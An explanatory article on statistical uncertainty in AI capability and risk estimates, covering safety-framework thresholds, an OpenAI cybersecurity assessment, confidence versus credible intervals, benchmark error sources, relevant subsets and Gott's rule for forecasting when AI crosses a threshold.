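# Uncertainty in estimates of AI capability thresholds and risk levels

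## What is being estimated, and what an interval can mean

An estimate of AI capability describes what an AI system can do, and an estimate of AI risk describes how likely the system is to lead to harm. Governments, outside evaluators and the companies that build the most advanced systems rely on these estimates when they decide whether to release a system, how closely to guard it or when to slow down. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a system attempts a set of tasks and a person or a program grades the results. No test is exhaustive and nobody can test next year's systems, so careful estimates are given as ranges, such as a success rate between 50% and 70% or a date between 2027 and 2031. Many of these ranges are labeled "95%". The label has at least two quite different meanings, and a reader who confuses them can draw conclusions that the numbers do not support.

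The estimates matter most near a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer, evaluator or regulator says the risk changes or new safeguards are due. Developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to these thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system at the "High" threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and a system at the "Critical" threshold needs them even during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs thresholds with protective measures, though Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a system has passed one.

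A recent case is OpenAI's assessment of its system Astra against its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A system meets this threshold if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this threshold. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that this preliminary evidence and a separate security incident had led it to slow the scaling of its training. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the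 threshold. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### Capability, date and risk

People often confuse three unknowns: how capable a tested system is now, when an AI system will first reach a capability threshold, and how likely the harm is that the threshold is meant to warn of.

Evaluators can learn more about an existing system's present capability by testing it more. They may express this capability as a success rate on a set of tasks or as a time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a stated probability. The evaluator METR uses time horizons.

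The crossing date is harder to determine, even in hindsight. OpenAI's announcements give the dates when the company reached its conclusions, but Astra may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested for it, and another developer's system may have had it earlier still. If no system has reached a threshold, testing today's systems cannot directly reveal the crossing date, so estimating it requires extending a trend or making a judgement.

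The risk level is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period or number of uses. It depends on capability, who has access, what they want, how well the safeguards hold and how well potential victims defend themselves. OpenAI's announcement placed Astra at the Critical threshold and also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. These judgments are consistent because better refusals can lower the risk without changing the underlying ability. On a set of tests in which people try to trick a system into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some requests still got through, and the chance of harm also depends on how many people try and how often, so 91.5% is not a probability of safety.

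A range for one of these unknowns is therefore not a range for another. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) use the term "construct drift" for the general mistake of computing the uncertainty of one quantity and then using it to support a conclusion about a different one.

### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Suppose an evaluator picks 100 tasks at random from a very large pool, and an AI system completes 60 of them. The quantity being estimated is the system's success rate over the whole pool.

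The point estimate, the single best figure, is 60%. On its own it gives no idea how far off it might be. For that the evaluator can compute a confidence interval, a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples. The usual approximate formula for a 95% interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10,

or about 50% to 70%. The square root measures how much the observed rate would typically vary from one sample of 100 tasks to the next, and 1.96 is the number of such units on either side of the centre that takes in 95% of a bell curve. Sample size matters a good deal. With 20 tasks, and 12 successes, the same formula gives a range from under 40% to over 80%.

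Coverage is the share of repeated uses in which an interval procedure contains the true value. If a thousand evaluators each picked their own 100 tasks from the pool and applied the formula, about 950 of their intervals would contain the true rate. The true rate stays fixed, while the data, and therefore the ends of the interval, vary (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*).

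So the 95% describes the procedure, and it doesn't imply that the true rate in this case has a 95% chance of lying between 50% and 70%. An extreme example shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator ignores the test results and rolls a twenty-sided die. If she rolls 1 to 19, she reports that the success rate is between 0% and 100%. If she rolls 20, she reports that it is between 101% and 102%. Nobody would use this procedure, but it meets the definition of exactly 95% coverage, whatever the true rate. Yet anyone can tell with certainty whether each range she reports is right or wrong.

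To get a probability for the case at hand, the evaluator needs a prior, the probabilities she gives to the possible success rates before she sees the data. Suppose she treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. She then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior, multiplying the prior probability of each rate by the probability of getting 60 successes in 100 at that rate and rescaling the results to add up to one. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior, in this case about 50% to 69%. Here the range is fixed and the uncertainty is about the rate. The 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior, the statistical model (the set of equations fitted to the results) and the data. A sceptic whose prior carried as much weight as 50 earlier tasks with 10 successes would get an interval of about 39% to 55% from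 the same 100 results, and both calculations would be correct.

With the even-handed prior, the two kinds of interval are almost the same, which is probably why people get away with confusing them. Haußmann and colleagues illustrate this with an event whose true probability is 35%. After one observation the posterior still looks much like the prior, and after 10,000 it matches the curve a statistician would draw without a prior. The two intervals can diverge when the data are few, the prior is strong or the statistical model is wrong.

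A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation. If the same AI system attempts ten more tasks from the pool, it will not always complete six, even if its true success rate is exactly 60%. A range that contains the result at least 95% of the time has to run from about three successes to nine, or 30% to 90%, which is far wider than the confidence interval. More testing would narrow the confidence interval almost to a point, but it would not reduce the role of luck in the next ten tasks. Forecasts of a crossing date face the same problem, because estimating a trend's average slope precisely is not enough to predict precisely when a particular system will arrive.

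### Calibration and coherence

Probabilities that express belief need their own standard, and two are in common use. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of fifty events, about forty of them should occur. If she gives 80% intervals for fifty quantities, about forty of those intervals should contain the true value. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

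Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, which ensures that no set of bets at those odds is certain to lose. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI system will cross a threshold by the end of 2027, but only a 50% chance that one will by the end of 2028. An opponent sells her a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the crossing happens by the end of 2027. He then buys a ticket from her for $50 that pays $100 if it happens by the end of 2028. She is certain to lose at least $10, because whenever her ticket pays $100, she owes him $100 on his. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

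Trivedi and Nord trace the two meanings of "95%" to this difference in standards. Confidence intervals come from frequentists, who judge a method by its long-run performance, while credible intervals come from Bayesians, who judge beliefs by their coherence. Coherent beliefs can still be wrong. A forecaster who is 99% sure that no system will cross a threshold this decade can make all her other probabilities consistent with that one. No bookmaker could then offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but that guarantees her a loss, however badly her forecasts turn out.

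### What a range includes and leaves out

An interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. For tests of AI systems, the main possible sources are random variation between runs, the choice of tasks, measurement error, the form of the statistical model, and the possibility that the test does not measure the ability of interest. Many published results account for none of these. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

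The width of an interval depends on which sources of uncertainty it includes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 100 programming tasks and scored five attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. If the calculation includes only the variation between attempts, the 95% intervals are ±1.9 and ±1.5 points, which do not overlap. But a different and equally reasonable set of 100 tasks would have given different scores, and including that uncertainty widens the intervals to ±4.7 and ±5.5 points. A task-by-task comparison puts Claude's lead between −1.4 and +9.7 points, so Claude may not be ahead.

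Both calculations are legitimate, because they have different targets. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a test has *n* questions and a system attempts each one *k* times, the variance of its average score (the square of its typical error) is roughly

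B/*n* + W/(*nk*),

where B is the variation in performance from question to question and W is the variation between attempts at the same question. Benchmark accuracy involves only the second term, which shrinks with every extra run. Generalized accuracy involves both, and no number of reruns will reduce the first. The balance between B and W differs from test to test. In *New Report* (2026), its summary of the work, NIST describes two sets of questions on which the tested systems averaged roughly 83%: word problems about simple tables, and judgements of whether arguments are valid. The systems were more consistent on any single table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. For a better estimate on the tables, then, an evaluator would do well to write new questions.

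This assumes that the questions resemble a random sample from some larger set, but often they don't. In Bean and colleagues' review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever tasks were easy to get.

Measurement error is harder to see because repeating a test does not expose it. If a faulty test rejects a correct solution, it will do so on every run, and extra runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Scoring rules can also shift results. In their own study, Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That rule may be reasonable, but it means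 the ± figures do not reflect cases where a user's system runs out of steps and leaves the work unfinished.

Every interval also depends on the form of its statistical model. If a model fits a straight line to a trend that curves, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong line. Haußmann and colleagues class this as an error that persists even with infinite data. Less obvious assumptions can also make an interval misleading. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines, asks evaluators to explain what they assumed about independence and clustering, how they checked it and what would change if they were wrong. In the programming study, the 100 tasks came from only 17 engineers, but the main intervals treat them as 100 separate draws. If tasks by the same engineer tend to suit the same systems, those intervals are too narrow, though it is hard to say by how much.

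The last source of error is a mismatch between the test and the ability that people care about. A test without this mismatch has construct validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the degree to which a measure supports appropriate inferences about an underlying attribute. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, which is harder. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. These expert-led trials are much more direct evidence about the threshold than the perfect score, but they have no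 natural ± figure.

One kind of error makes test scores too low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a system can do, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more capability. An interval that extends equally far above and below a test score does not account for this error.

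## Building an interval from a pivotal statistic

Many textbook confidence intervals, including the ± formula for a success rate, are built from a pivotal statistic, or pivot. A pivot is a function of the data and the unknown quantity being estimated, and its probability distribution does not depend on any unknown quantity. An evaluator can't calculate the pivot's value, because its formula includes the unknown quantity, but she can use its known distribution to get a range for that quantity.

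### From pivot to interval

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system the same test 25 times, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. She knows from long experience with the test that their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is 10 points. The 25 scores average 62. She wants to know μ, the average the system would reach over an unlimited number of runs.

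Averages vary less than single scores do. An average of 25 scores has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2 points, so the pivot is

(average − μ) / 2.

This is the difference between the observed average and the true average μ, in units of 2 points. It follows the standard bell curve, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the value of μ. If the system were ten points better, the observed average and μ would both go up by ten, and the difference between them would vary just as before.

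Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 units of its centre, there is a 95% chance before the runs that

−1.96 < (average − μ) / 2 < 1.96.

All that remains is to isolate μ. Multiplying through by 2 gives −3.92 < average − μ < 3.92, and rearranging gives

average − 3.92 < μ < average + 3.92.

With an average of 62, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58.1 to 65.9.

In practice she would rarely know the standard deviation, but she can estimate it from the same 25 scores and divide by the estimate instead. The result, known as Student's t, is still a pivot, with a slightly wider distribution that depends only on the number of runs. For 25 runs, 1.96 becomes 2.06, and if the estimate is 10 points, the interval widens to between 57.9 and 66.1. A success rate has no exact pivot because the amount of random variation depends on the rate itself, so the interval of 50% to 70% for 60 successes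 in 100 tasks was only approximate.

Using a pivot is a shortcut to a more general method. For each possible value of the unknown, the statistician picks a set of results that would occur 95% of the time if that value were true. She then collects the data and keeps every value whose set includes the observed result. She will keep the true value 95% of the time, but the values she keeps may not form a sensible range, and she may keep none at all.

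### Neyman's guarantee

The statistician Jerzy Neyman developed the theory behind this method. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937), he told the practical statistician to perform the experiment, calculate the two limits, and state that the true value lies between them. If she always works at the 99% level, about 99% of her statements will be correct in the long run, even if each one is about an unrelated problem. This guarantee holds only if she has the right probability law for the data each time, which in the example above means that the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent.

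Neyman then supposed that the sample has been drawn and the limits are 1 and 2. He asked whether there is now a 99% probability that the true value lies between them, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative". The true value is a constant, like the thousandth decimal of π. Neyman didn't know that digit, but no random experiment determines it, so in his theory the probability that it lies in any given range is either zero or one.

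Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers bet on. Knowing where the roulette ball stopped doesn't help the organiser guess where the gamblers put their money. Similarly, Neyman's theory doesn't help the statistician guess the true value once the data are in.

Neyman wrote in 1941 that when we use an interval, we decide to behave as if the true value were inside it, without holding any belief about whether it is. Other statisticians had been uneasy from the start. When Neyman first presented the idea in 1934, Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", since people want to know the chance that the truth lies within these particular limits. Ronald Fisher warned that different intervals for the same data could contradict each other.

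### The lost submersible

An example that statisticians have used since the 1930s shows what worried Fisher. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a rescue. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the craft. Two bubbles rise to the surface. Each is equally likely to have come from any point along the craft, independently of the other. The rescuers must use the bubbles to estimate where the hatch is.

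No bubble can start more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must lie within 5 metres of both bubbles. If the bubbles are *d* metres apart, the hatch must be somewhere in a stretch of 10 − *d* metres centred on the midpoint between them. This stretch is shorter when the bubbles are farther apart, because bubbles that are far apart must have come from near opposite ends of the craft, while bubbles that are close together could have come from almost anywhere along it.

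The rescuers happen to have four statisticians on board, each with a 50% interval.

The pivotal interval uses the average bubble position minus the hatch position. This difference has the same distribution wherever the hatch is. Its probability density peaks at zero and falls linearly to zero at 5 metres on either side. The chance that the difference exceeds *c* metres in either direction is (1 − *c*/5)². Setting this to one half gives *c* = 5 − 5/√2, or about 1.46 metres, so the interval is the average position ± 1.46 metres.

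The nonparametric interval runs from one bubble to the other. Both bubbles lie to the left of the hatch a quarter of the time and both lie to the right a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the hatch the other half of the time.

The most powerful interval is the same, except that it leaves out impossible positions when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. Statisticians of Neyman's school judge intervals by how often they exclude false values, and this one excludes them more often than all the others do.

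The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that makes every hatch position equally likely. After the bubbles appear, the positions that are still possible remain equally likely, so the statistician takes the middle half of them.

All four have exactly 50% coverage. But the rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are, and they can ask how often each interval contains the hatch when the bubbles have that spacing. With bubbles 0.5 metres apart, the average position is equally likely to be anywhere within 4.75 metres of the hatch. The pivotal interval succeeds only if it is within 1.46 metres, so its coverage is 1.46/4.75, or about 31%. The same reasoning gives the other figures:

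| 50% interval | Bubbles at 1 m and 1.5 m | Coverage at this spacing | Bubbles at 0.5 m and 9.5 m | Coverage at this spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | −0.21 to 2.71 | 31% | 3.54 to 6.46 | 100% |
| Nonparametric | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | 0.5 to 9.5 | 100% |
| Most powerful | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | 4.5 to 5.5 | 100% |
| Bayesian | −1.13 to 3.63 | 50% | 4.75 to 5.25 | 50% |

When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5. The pivotal interval contains that whole range, so it is certain to contain the hatch, even though its stated confidence is still 50%. The most powerful interval is also right 50% of the time overall, but its accuracy depends on how far apart the bubbles are. It always contains the hatch when they are at least 5 metres apart, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, it contains the hatch only one time in three.

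### Three ways to misread an interval

Morey and colleagues use the example against three common beliefs about confidence intervals.

The "fundamental confidence fallacy" is the belief that a particular 50% interval has a 50% chance of containing the truth. The 9-metre case refutes it. The belief also leads to a contradiction when there are several 50% intervals for the same data. With the bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the most powerful interval lies inside the pivotal one, which lies inside the Bayesian one. If each had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, there would be no chance that the hatch was in the gaps between them. The rescuers would have to believe that the hatch is either in a particular half-metre of sea or more than two metres from the middle of it. In 1941, Neyman used nested intervals to show why nobody should read confidence intervals this way.

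The "precision fallacy" is the belief that a narrow interval means precise knowledge. The pivotal interval is 2.93 metres wide whether the bubbles leave one metre of possible hatch positions or 9.5. The nonparametric interval is worse than uninformative, because it is narrowest when the rescuers know least. The most powerful interval can be the same whether they know very little or almost exactly where the hatch is. If the ship radios an interval from 1 to 1.5, the bubbles could have been at 1 and 1.5, which leaves 9.5 metres of possible positions, or at −3.5 and 6, which proves that the hatch is between 1 and 1.5.

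The "likelihood fallacy" is the belief that values inside an interval are more plausible than those outside it. When the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5, every hatch position from −3.5 to 6 fits the data equally well, but the most powerful interval leaves out almost all of these positions. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the pivotal interval includes positions where the hatch cannot be.

Morey and colleagues also examine an interval that researchers use in practice, for the share of variation in an experiment that comes from differences between groups. In their example, three groups of ten people have averages that are unusually close together. The 68% confidence interval for the share runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks very precise for thirty people, but a Bayesian interval from the same data is much wider. If the group averages are very slightly closer, the 68% confidence interval contains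 no values, while the 70% interval still contains some. Morey and colleagues found several published papers that reported intervals stuck at zero in this way without comment.

When the standard deviation is known, the usual 95% confidence interval for a normal mean coincides exactly with the 95% Bayesian interval from a flat prior. In other cases, the two kinds of interval can differ, even though both are labeled 95%.

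### Relevant subsets

Fisher argued that the data can belong to a recognisable class in which the interval contains the true value more or less often than its stated confidence level. Statisticians call such a class a relevant subset. For the pivotal interval, samples with bubbles less than a metre apart form one such subset.

Tests of AI systems can raise the same problem. Suppose a pool of tasks is half easy and half hard, and a system can do 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for a true success rate of 60%. An evaluator draws 100 tasks at random and gets 60 easy ones. With this mix, the system will probably complete about 66 tasks, and the usual 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 83% of the time. Over all possible draws, the interval does contain the true rate about 95% of the time. But the evaluator can see that this draw favored the system, so she should weight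 the easy and hard tasks to match the pool rather than quote the 95%.

Neyman would judge the interval over every sample that might have occurred, and Fisher only over those that resemble the actual one. Both approaches are mathematically valid, so the same interval has two long-run success rates, and it's not obvious which one a user should quote.

### Betting against an interval

One way to decide is to ask which number a person could safely bet on, an idea from *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (Buehler, 1959). *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) explains it with two players. Peter publishes 95% intervals and agrees to bet, at the matching odds of 19 to 1, that each one contains the true value. Paula sees the same data and has no other information about that value. After each experiment, she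 can bet against Peter's interval or pass.

Cousins, a physicist, applies this to quantities that cannot be negative, such as the mass of a particle. Measurement error can make the reading *x* negative. If the error follows a standard bell curve, the usual 95% upper limit is *x* + 1.64. When the reading is −2, Peter has to declare that the mass is below −0.36, which is impossible. If Paula bets only when the reading is below −1.64, she wins every time.

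Paula can also make money by betting whenever the reading is below zero, even though Peter's limit often looks reasonable in these cases. Whatever the true mass is, the limit fails in at least 10% of them, and at 19 to 1 she needs only 5% to break even. Because she doesn't know the true mass, a strategy that worked only for some masses would be a gamble. Buehler's formal definition of a relevant subset therefore requires the coverage within it to differ from the stated level by at least some fixed amount, in the same direction, whatever the truth is.

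A person can lose to Paula without being incoherent. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, show this with a small example. Each of two independent draws is equally likely to be an unknown whole number, one less than that number, or one more. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains the unknown number 7/9 of the time (78%). If the draws are 3 and 5, the number must be 4, so the interval contains it. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single point 3, and its coverage falls to 1/3.

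Suppose someone sees two 3s and still puts the probability at 7/9, and the probability of the opposite at 2/9. These add up to one, so no opponent can guarantee that she loses money on this one occasion. Buehler's opponent beats her only over many bets. Pawitan and colleagues strengthen the argument by adding a market of well-informed players, who would price the bet at 1/3. An opponent can then sell her the bet at 7/9, buy it in the market at 1/3 and keep the difference immediately.

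According to Cousins, ruling out every subset with even slightly different coverage proved too strict, because many otherwise reasonable intervals fail. Even the Student's t interval has relevant subsets, since wide intervals contain the true mean more often than narrow ones. After work by G. K. Robinson and others in the 1970s, statisticians settled on the milder requirement that an interval have no relevant subset in which its coverage is too low. Coverage above the stated level is acceptable because it errs on the side of safety.

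Bayesian intervals pass this test, provided that the probabilities in the prior add up to one. A 95% credible interval has a 95% posterior probability for every possible data set, so its coverage within any class of data sets that Paula picks must average 95% over the prior. The coverage within that class therefore can't be below 95% at every true value. However, the interval often doesn't have 95% coverage at each true value.

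### Bet-proof intervals

Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, try to get both properties. In their version, an inspector may object to any published 95% interval. She wins 1 if the interval misses the true value and loses 1/19 if it contains it. They call an interval procedure "bet-proof" if no strategy gives her positive expected winnings at every possible true value. Drawing on earlier literature, they report that a procedure is bet-proof exactly when, for some prior, its intervals always contain a Bayesian credible interval of the same level.

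The standard interval for a normal mean with a known standard deviation is bet-proof. An example from the statistician David Cox shows that making intervals shorter on average can lose this property. A coin toss decides whether a scientist measures with a good instrument, whose error has a standard deviation of 1, or a bad one, whose error has a standard deviation of 5, and she knows which one she got. The standard 95% interval is ±1.96 standard deviations in either case. She could get shorter intervals on average by using ±2.58 standard deviations with the good instrument and ±1.70 with the bad one, and the overall coverage would still be 95%. But the inspector would object whenever the bad instrument came up, because the coverage is then only about 91%.

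Some intervals in common use do far worse. Economists often estimate the effect of one thing on another using an "instrument", a third variable that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. When the instrument barely shifts the supposed cause, the inspector can win almost 5% of a unit per interval against a popular 95% method, which is the theoretical maximum. She would do no better against an interval that includes every possible value 95% of the time and is empty otherwise.

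This method sometimes returns the whole range of possible values, which always contains the true value. For overall coverage to be exactly 95%, the intervals it returns the rest of the time must miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Müller and Norets prove that every method with exact coverage that sometimes returns the whole range has this defect. These methods include Fieller's method for ratios, which matters for crossing dates.

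In their repair, the statistician first chooses a prior and computes the credible interval, which satisfies the inspector. She then enlarges it just enough to reach 95% coverage at every true value, while keeping the average length as small as possible. The repaired intervals are not always longer than those from standard methods. For estimates of how quickly an economic series returns to its average after a shock, they were up to 11% shorter on average than one standard method's and up to 7% shorter than another's. With weak instruments they were often longer, as they should be if the old ones were overconfident. The drawback is that someone has to choose a prior, although the coverage guarantee no longer depends on choosing it well.

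### Confidence as a forecast

Scott Lee, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thinks frequentists can say something useful about a single interval without a prior. In *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), Lee starts by asking what probability you would give that an interval contains the true value if your prediction were going to be scored.

Fair scoring requires a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a 50% interval, always forecasting 100% has an expected score of 0.5, while always forecasting 50% has an expected score of 0.25, the lowest of any constant forecast. In general, the best constant forecast is the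 interval's stated level, whatever the unknown value is.

Lee reads Neyman's instruction to "state" that the interval contains the truth as a constant forecast of 100%, which is a poor forecast. The slogan that an interval "either covers or it doesn't" is true but gives the forecaster no number to report. In a companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026), Lee argues that Neyman's mathematics contains both the zero-or-one probability and the 95% probability, which differ only in how much information they take as given.

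A forecaster should therefore revise the stated level when she knows something that changes the coverage. Lee requires the revised coverage to be the same whatever the true value is, so that the forecaster can calculate it without knowing that value. The spacing of the bubbles meets this condition. In Lee's simulations, using the width of the nonparametric interval lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.12. A nonparametric interval 2.5 metres wide contains the hatch about 33% of the time, so the forecaster should state a level of 33% for it.

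This also deals with the nested intervals. Lee points out that two intervals taken together form a new procedure with its own coverage. In the simulations, the pivotal and the most powerful interval each contained the hatch while the other missed it about 8.5% of the time, so the hatch is sometimes in the gap between them. With bubbles 0.5 metres apart, a forecaster would give the pivotal interval a 31% chance of containing the hatch, the most powerful one 5% and the gap the remaining 26%. These forecasts are consistent only because she no longer gives both intervals 50%. On the submersible, Lee and the critics end up with the same numbers, since a Bayesian with a flat prior would make exactly these forecasts.

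### Where the two sides still differ

They differ when the coverage depends on the unknown value. Lee admits that his condition is "a very strong assumption" that usually fails in practice, and he advises using the stated level when it does. He argues that any other forecast would help for some true values and hurt for others, but Cousins's example is an exception. The coverage there for readings below zero varies with the true mass, so Lee's condition fails, but the coverage never exceeds 90%. A forecaster who says 90% for those readings and 95% for the rest will therefore do better than one who always says 95%, whatever the mass is. Lee leaves quantities with known limits, which include success rates and probabilities of harm, to case-by-case simulation.

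Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about outside information. If the rescuers know that the current was pushing the craft east, a Bayesian can include that in the prior, but Lee's forecaster can use only the experiment's design and the data. Frequentists would say this is a strength, because nobody can bias the answer by choosing a convenient prior. It is a serious handicap when the data are thin and the outside information is good.

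Pawitan and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that a confidence level does apply to the particular interval calculated, as long as the calculation uses all the information in the data and so leaves no relevant subset for an opponent to exploit. Their formula looks like a Bayesian posterior, but its prior is derived mathematically rather than from anyone's opinion.

The difference matters most when the question is about a fixed value, such as a capability threshold. Morey and colleagues give a legal example. Florida could not execute a prisoner whose true IQ was below 70, so a court would want the probability that his was below 70. A confidence interval, whose ends move with the data, doesn't give that probability. Similarly, the evaluator whose system averaged 62 may want to know the chance that its true average is above a threshold of 65. Lee's forecast gives her 95% for the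 interval from 58.1 to 65.9 but doesn't give a separate probability for the part above 65. She could pick a new confidence level that puts the upper limit at 65, but Neyman's guarantee is for levels chosen before seeing the data.

A Bayesian with a flat prior would put the chance that the system's true average is over the threshold of 65 at about 6.7%, and a different prior would give a different figure. A frequentist could calculate that a system whose true average was exactly 65 would score 62 or lower about 6.7% of the time. The two numbers agree in this simple case, but only the Bayesian one is a probability that the system is over the threshold.

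## Dating an event from the time already elapsed

A pivot can also produce an interval for a date, and the simplest one uses only how long a process has lasted so far. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's history. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the history had passed and the Wall would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and the Wall would stand for another two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells this story and then disputes Gott's reasoning.

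### Gott's rule

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) presents the general version of this method. Gott extends Copernicus's claim that the Earth has no special place in the universe by assuming that an observer has no special place in time.

Let *a* be the time elapsed and *f* the time remaining. The pivot is the elapsed fraction, *a*/(*a* + *f*). If the present is a random moment in the process, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the process turns out to last. There is then a 95% chance that

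1/40 < *a*/(*a* + *f*) < 39/40.

Turning each fraction upside down gives 40/39 < 1 + *f*/*a* < 40. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by *a* gives

*a*/39 < *f* < 39*a*.

By the same algebra, the chance that a process will last for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). For *Y* = 1, this gives an even chance that it will last at least as long again.

Gott (2007) reported the rule's results in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day the 1993 paper came out, 40 had since closed, all within their 95% limits. For the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case still open, which is very close to the expected 95% success rate.

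The rule's very wide intervals help it to be right, since the upper limit is always 1,521 times the lower one. When President Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of earlier presidents, Gott got 72 to 4,295 more days. Adding the election calendar and the two-term limit narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days, so all three intervals were right, but the rule's was the least informative.

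### Two starting points for advanced AI

A forecaster can estimate when AI will cross a capability threshold by treating the wait for it as the process. The usual threshold in this literature is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Most accounts date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years, the 95% interval for the remaining wait is 70/39 to 70 × 39 years, or 1.8 to 2,730 years.

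Another forecaster might treat deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as the relevant process. It took off 14 years ago, in 2012, so her interval for the time remaining runs from 0.36 to 546 years. Three scientists got the same figures in 1993 for Britain's Conservative government, which had also lasted 14 years. The rule's only input is age, so it gives the same interval for a government and a research field of the same age.

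Both AI intervals are equally justified as 95% intervals, since they come from the same pivot and the same assumption about the present moment, but they lead to very different expectations. Starting from 1956, the chance that the wait ends within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the even-chance date is 2096. Starting from 2012, the chance is 10/24, or about 42%, and the even-chance date is 2040. The difference comes entirely from the choice of starting point, and the rule provides no basis for that choice.

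In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson used two plays to show that different starting points lead to contradictions. Suppose play A has run for 30 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives B a 50% chance of running for another 10 weeks. The situation "both plays are running" is also 10 weeks old, so the rule gives it 50% too. These two figures can be equal only if A is certain to be running whenever B is, which is absurd.

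One reader replied that anyone who finds both plays running hasn't arrived at a random moment in A's run, because she can't have come before B opened. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who knows that deep learning has begun can't treat the present as a random moment since 1956. Another reader pointed out that something else has always started more recently, so the objection can rule out any starting point, including 2012.

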